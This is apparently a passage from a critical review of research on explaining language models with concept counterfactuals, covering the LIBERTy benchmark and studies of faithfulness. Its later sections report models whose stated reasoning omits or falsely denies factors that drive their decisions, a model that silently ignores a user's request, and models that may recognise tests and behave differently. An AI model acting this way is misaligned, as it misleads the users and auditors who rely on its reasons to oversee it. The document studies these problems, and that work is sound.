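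One possible cause is how the texts express absence. In a printed example, GPT-4o leaves out a symptom that the patient doesn't have. An editor told to make weakness "absent" might instead write that the patient doesn't feel weak, and a classifier may react differently when a symptom is denied than when it isn't mentioned. Nobody has tested this, but reading a sample of Gemini's edits would be a quick way to start.

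Approx's result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Approx matches on the other concepts, including mediators, so it too ignores the consequences of a change, yet its error was 0.10 lower than generation's.

A simpler explanation is that each benchmark favours texts that resemble its references. CEBaB's references are edits. LIBERTy's references and every text in its matching pool come from GPT-4o, working from the simulator's templates, whereas the generated texts come from a different model. Classifiers trained on the simulator's texts should be the most sensitive to this difference, and generation does trail Approx by more for the fine-tuned models (0.12) than for the prompted ones (0.07). Without the disease data, generation has a slightly lower error than Approx for the prompted models (0.48 against 0.50). For GPT-4o on CVs, it had the lowest error of all the methods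 (0.43) but also the lowest order-faithfulness (0.60).

The editor also never receives the persona and template as separate inputs, so it can't rebuild the text from them as the simulator does. This may add to its error, but it can't explain why matching did better, because a match usually has a different persona and template. Averaging doesn't explain much of matching's advantage either. Toker and colleagues average over three matches and apparently use only one edit, but on CEBaB, averaging over ten edits helped generation only slightly.

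### The puzzle of the best matcher

Much of the winning method's lead comes from one explained model, a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The method's own encoder is a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the label. The method's error was 0.16 for the explained DeBERTa, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o, and for Llama it did no better than the general sentence encoder. An auditor of a commercial language model should therefore expect results close to the weaker scores.

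Even so, 0.16 is surprisingly good. An encoder trained on the label should place texts with similar labels close together. Suppose we look for the male counterpart of the woman with a bachelor's degree, who is a potential hire. The nearest man will probably be another potential hire, so DeBERTa will score both about the same and the estimated effect of gender will be near zero. But the simulated counterfactual was a man with a master's degree and the label "recommended". Gat and colleagues saw this kind of failure on CEBaB, where training an encoder on star ratings made its matches worse.

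In the disease data, matching on the label makes sense because the disease is a common cause of the symptoms. In the other two datasets the label is an effect of the concepts, yet the method did just as well. For DeBERTa on workplace violence, the error was only 0.11. Toker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces representations suited to the task, but this doesn't explain why the matches have the right outputs and not merely similar ones. The code and data are public, so other researchers can investigate why, but until they do, the result is a weak basis for recommending the method.

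### What to tell the editor

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for generation, using the CV data and the three fine-tuned models.

| Prompt | Instruction | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only change | Change the concept and nothing else | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix all | Described as keeping all other concepts fixed | **0.54** | **0.58** |
| Fix confounders | Keep the listed confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
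| Mediators and confounders | Keep confounders fixed, let listed mediators change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The paper calls "mediators and confounders" the best prompt and uses it in all the other experiments. But "fix all" has the better average on both measures, and "mediators and confounders" doesn't have the lowest error for any of the three models. The main results may therefore make generation look slightly worse than it is, though a gain of 0.03 would still leave it well behind Approx.

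The comparison suggests that naming the mediators helps little without information on how strongly, or in which direction, they should change. It doesn't show that keeping mediators fixed works better even when the reference is a total effect, because the printed "fix all" prompt, contrary to its name and description, lets Gemini change anything. The prompt describes some of the listed concepts as causally linked to the target and adds that they "may require adjustments".

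All four errors are close to what a method that always reports no effect would get on these data. Gemini-1.5-Pro is also a 2024 model, and a current one would probably follow the instructions more reliably, but it would have no more information about the simulator's equations.

### From a simulated world to a real one

Toker and colleagues argue that a simulation can test explanations even if its formulas are made up, such as one that determines education from race. An explanation is faithful if it describes the explained model, and the model's output for a given pair of texts is a fact, whether its behaviour reflects real causes, simulated ones or accidental correlations. They add that language models now write a growing share of the texts that classifiers receive.

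This is a good defence of the references, but it doesn't show that the method with the lowest error in the simulation will also have the lowest error elsewhere. The reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy is evidence that rankings can change between datasets.

The simulation favours matching partly because the pool of texts comes from the same process as the text to be explained. This is realistic, since a firm that screens CVs has thousands of old ones from the same kind of applicant. LIBERTy's program also draws the persona and template independently of the concepts, and every common cause of two concepts is on the list, which is unrealistic. With real CVs, graduates may write differently from other applicants, and a match would bring that difference into the estimated effect of a degree. Editing the original statement would keep the applicant's own style. The simulation removes the confounding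 that would hurt matching most but keeps the knock-on effects that editors can't foresee.

Three changes to the experiment would distinguish between these explanations. People could edit LIBERTy's texts by hand. If the paper is right about human editing, these edits should score as badly as Gemini's. GPT-4o could do the editing, which would remove the difference in source. The simulator could also let the template depend on education without listing it as a concept, to measure how much worse matching performs.

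No independent group appears to have rerun the benchmark. The one published reuse is a paper by Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, which shares two authors with LIBERTy and uses only its medical posts, not its reference effects. The three language models in that paper agreed on the concepts for these posts but not for real film reviews. This may be because a list of seven symptoms covers nearly everything a model uses in a simulated post, while models also respond to unlisted features of real texts.

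## Auditing language models and their stated reasons with concept effects

Toker and colleagues also used LIBERTy's pairs of texts, which differ in a known way, to examine the models themselves. For each pair, they add up the absolute changes in the explained model's class probabilities, so an effect of (−0.30, −0.10, +0.40) counts as 0.80. The average over all changes to a concept is the model's sensitivity to that concept. It ranges from 0, if the output never changes, to 2, if all the probability moves to other classes every time. They also simulate the same quantity for the true label.

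### Does GPT-4o ignore race, gender and age?

These are the sensitivities for the CV data:

| Concept | True effect | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as share of true effect | Llama-3.1 | T5 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.636 | 0.417 | 66% | 0.374 | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.208 | 56% | 0.283 | 0.398 |
| Age | 0.913 | 0.355 | 39% | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.209 | 0.237 | 113% | 0.336 | 0.086 |
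| Education | 1.357 | 0.679 | 50% | 0.437 | 1.143 |
| Experience | 0.866 | 0.727 | 84% | 0.381 | 0.168 |
| Volunteering | 0.586 | 0.251 | 43% | 0.349 | 0.066 |
| Certificates | 0.599 | 0.227 | 38% | 0.329 | 0.443 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models respond less to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to avoid bias. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the comparison, has scores below the true effects for race, gender and age, but also for education, experience, volunteering and certificates. On average, its scores are 54% of the true effect for both the three demographic concepts and the four professional ones.

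A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o wasn't trained on the data. The true effects come from invented equations, so there is no reason to expect a model to reproduce them without training on their results. Even training doesn't guarantee a match, as T5's score of 0.066 for volunteering shows.

The scores also measure total effects, and in LIBERTy gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education. A model that ignored gender but gave education half its true weight would still respond to gender at about half the true rate, much as GPT-4o does. Training against bias should mainly reduce the direct effect, which these scores don't isolate.

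The workplace-violence data fit the researchers' explanation even less well. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race there is 0.724, well above the true effect of 0.484, while its scores for gender (0.594 against 1.271) and age (0.300 against 1.154) are below the true effects. The prompt may have contributed, because it lists race among the factors known to be linked to violence. Llama's scores for all seven concepts are between 0.21 and 0.23, which suggests that its output hardly depends on which concept changes, and that some of the 0.2 is a reaction to the rewriting itself.

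A better test would compare one model before and after this training, using the same CVs and changing only the stated gender. Until someone does this, post-training remains a plausible guess.

### Comparing reasons with effects

We can also ask a language model why it gave an answer and test its reply as an explanation. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with slightly different strengths. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills 85% of the time, age 62% of the time, and gender never. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender. One from before the swap cited the younger candidate's energy, and one from after it cited the older candidate's experience.

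They turned this comparison into a general method:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, with their current values and plausible alternatives.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The explained model answers each version 50 times, giving its reasons each time.
4. The concept's effect is the average difference between the answers to the original question and to the altered ones.
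5. GPT-4o judges how often the reasons imply that the concept influenced the answer.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between the effects and these rates of mention.

The difference in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

effect = Σ_y P(y | altered question) × log [P(y | altered question) / P(y | original question)].

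For the nurses, this is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. If the answers hadn't changed, it would be zero.

Estimates from 50 answers are noisy, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across questions, though possibly in different directions. The model also pulls each question's faithfulness score towards the dataset's average.

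They tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Explained model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both datasets, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models confidently. The individual questions are more informative. In the bake-sale question, wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned what the two men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. Across the bias questions, both GPT models' explanations consistently cited people's behaviour and left out their social identity, regardless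 of how much each affected the answers.

A model can score well even when its explanations omit an influential concept. For GPT-3.5 on the bake-sale question, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and wealth had an effect of 0.28. Its explanations always mentioned the tasks and almost never mentioned wealth, yet it scored 0.72 because naming the largest factor raises the correlation. Claude's score of 0.45 on the same question means little, since no concept had an effect above 0.03 and there was almost nothing to correlate.

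The medical results need more careful interpretation, because a clue that the model uses can have a small effect if other clues point to the same diagnosis. Claude's explanations for the cheerleader question never mentioned her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32), but almost always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). The omission is therefore stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the mentions are.

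### What reasoning traces leave out

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to monitor this text for signs of trouble. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for concepts that affect a model's decisions but aren't cited as reasons in the text. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 inputs per task and proposed concepts, and the researchers compared decisions on up to 2,500 pairs of altered inputs. They flagged a concept if it shifted the decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

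In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The edits changed names and pronouns but not qualifications, so their results are closer to a direct effect than LIBERTy's scores are. They also show the direction of the effect, which a sum of absolute changes doesn't. Across the three tasks, every flagged gender effect favoured women, and every flagged race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. These models were still sensitive to gender after post-training. The search also found effects that nobody had specified beforehand, such as the two Gemma models approving more loans when the application was written in a formal tone.

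Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning mentioned religion in 12.4% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

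Even perfectly faithful reasoning might not cite religion often enough to reach the 30% threshold. An effect of 3.7 points means that about 92 more decisions flipped in favour of the minority religion than against it. The published p-value implies that about 350 pairs flipped in total, roughly 220 in favour and 130 against. If the 130 and an equal number in the other direction had nothing to do with religion, then religion explains only about 90 of the 350, or 26%, and faithful reasoning would cite it in about a quarter of the flipped pairs. The observed rate is half that, so Claude's reasoning probably omits religion in some cases where it mattered, but the 30% threshold exaggerates the problem.

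The threshold can also be too lenient, because a denial counts as a mention. Grok often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called them irrelevant. If a model says ethnicity is irrelevant but ethnicity changes its decisions, the test doesn't flag the concept, even though a false denial is worse than not mentioning it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary user requests. An AI agent notices something odd in a model's responses, proposes causes, and tests each by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. One prompt was a request to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the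 model picked it in only 4 of 30.

Another user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and 27 of the reasoning traces included nothing about how to portray him. The peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses when a fictional name replaced Wilson's. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have had no warning that the model was about to ignore the request, although the reasoning contained no false reason.

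*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active both when a model reasons and when it answers directly. Across five models the overlap was generally high, but removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by very different amounts depending on the layer. Overlap alone therefore does not show that the shared features produced the answer.

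### Do a model's reasons help us predict it?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a simulatability test. Another model sees how the explained model answered one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, with and without seeing its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

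(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the score is 0.08/0.25 = 32%. The similar questions describe real cases, such as patients, that differ in at most two features. Scores for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 11% to 37%.

Most of this gain doesn't depend on the model having access to its own reasons. Replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer lowered the GPT-5 family's score only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in all five families at least 88% of the gain remained. A sensible argument for an answer apparently helps with prediction whichever model wrote it. The drop was consistent across families, so models may have some access to their own reasons, but this accounts for little of the gain.

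Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 answered this question in a similar way.

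Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for two Qwen models, whose explanations of odd behaviour in conversations didn't help any of five other models predict the effect of an edit. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Mayne and colleagues used tidy cases with a short list of features, while Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behaviour. An auditor is more likely to need an explanation for surprising behaviour.

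### Concepts nobody tested

An auditor's list of facts about the 14 television shows, such as their age, genre and popularity, would have left out the position that determined the choice. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't find a bias that the language model doesn't propose.

The list of concepts also affects the faithfulness score. For GPT-4o on the bake-sale question, the plain correlation over three concepts is −0.5, because the explanations name one concept and a different one has the effect. If we add eight concepts that have no effect and that the explanations don't mention, the correlation rises to −0.1, although the explanations are the same. Scores from lists of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

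Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues let the model being explained propose the concepts, which may bring up some that an auditor wouldn't think of. But when GPT-3.5 chose a nurse, its list of concepts would probably have left out gender.

### Faulty edits

Errors in the edits can make a model look better or worse than it is. Matton and colleagues give several examples. To remove a patient's gender from a medical question, GPT-4o deleted "man" but left "he". An incomplete edit makes the concept's effect look too small, so an explanation that omits the concept may be judged faithful. In a question about a Black man and a White woman, GPT-4o was supposed to swap only their races but also swapped their genders. This could make race look too influential and the explanations look less faithful than they are. Another edit deleted an ultrasound finding but left in the question about "this adnexal mass".

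Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen for edits that changed more than the intended concept, and discarded 42% of the proposed concepts. The screening may still have passed some bad edits and rejected some good ones. Mayne and colleagues found that edits in the style of Matton and colleagues produced medically inconsistent patients, so they use real cases instead. But when two features differ between the cases, the change in the answer can't be attributed to either one.

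### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It receives only one version of a question at a time, so it can't compare the two, but the wording can still reveal the test. One altered loan application combined the name Miguel Garcia with membership of a Hindu community, which is possible but unusual. If a model recognises such texts as bias tests and treats the applicants equally, the measured effect will be zero and won't reflect how the model treats the bank's actual customers.

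Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models knew they were being evaluated, and warn that this could distort future results. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests finds this awareness only when the model writes it down. Karvonen and colleagues point out that unmentioned awareness has no clean counterfactual, since no single edit turns a test into a real request. An auditor can reduce the risk by starting from a firm's own applications and making small edits, but a low measured effect would still be weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests.
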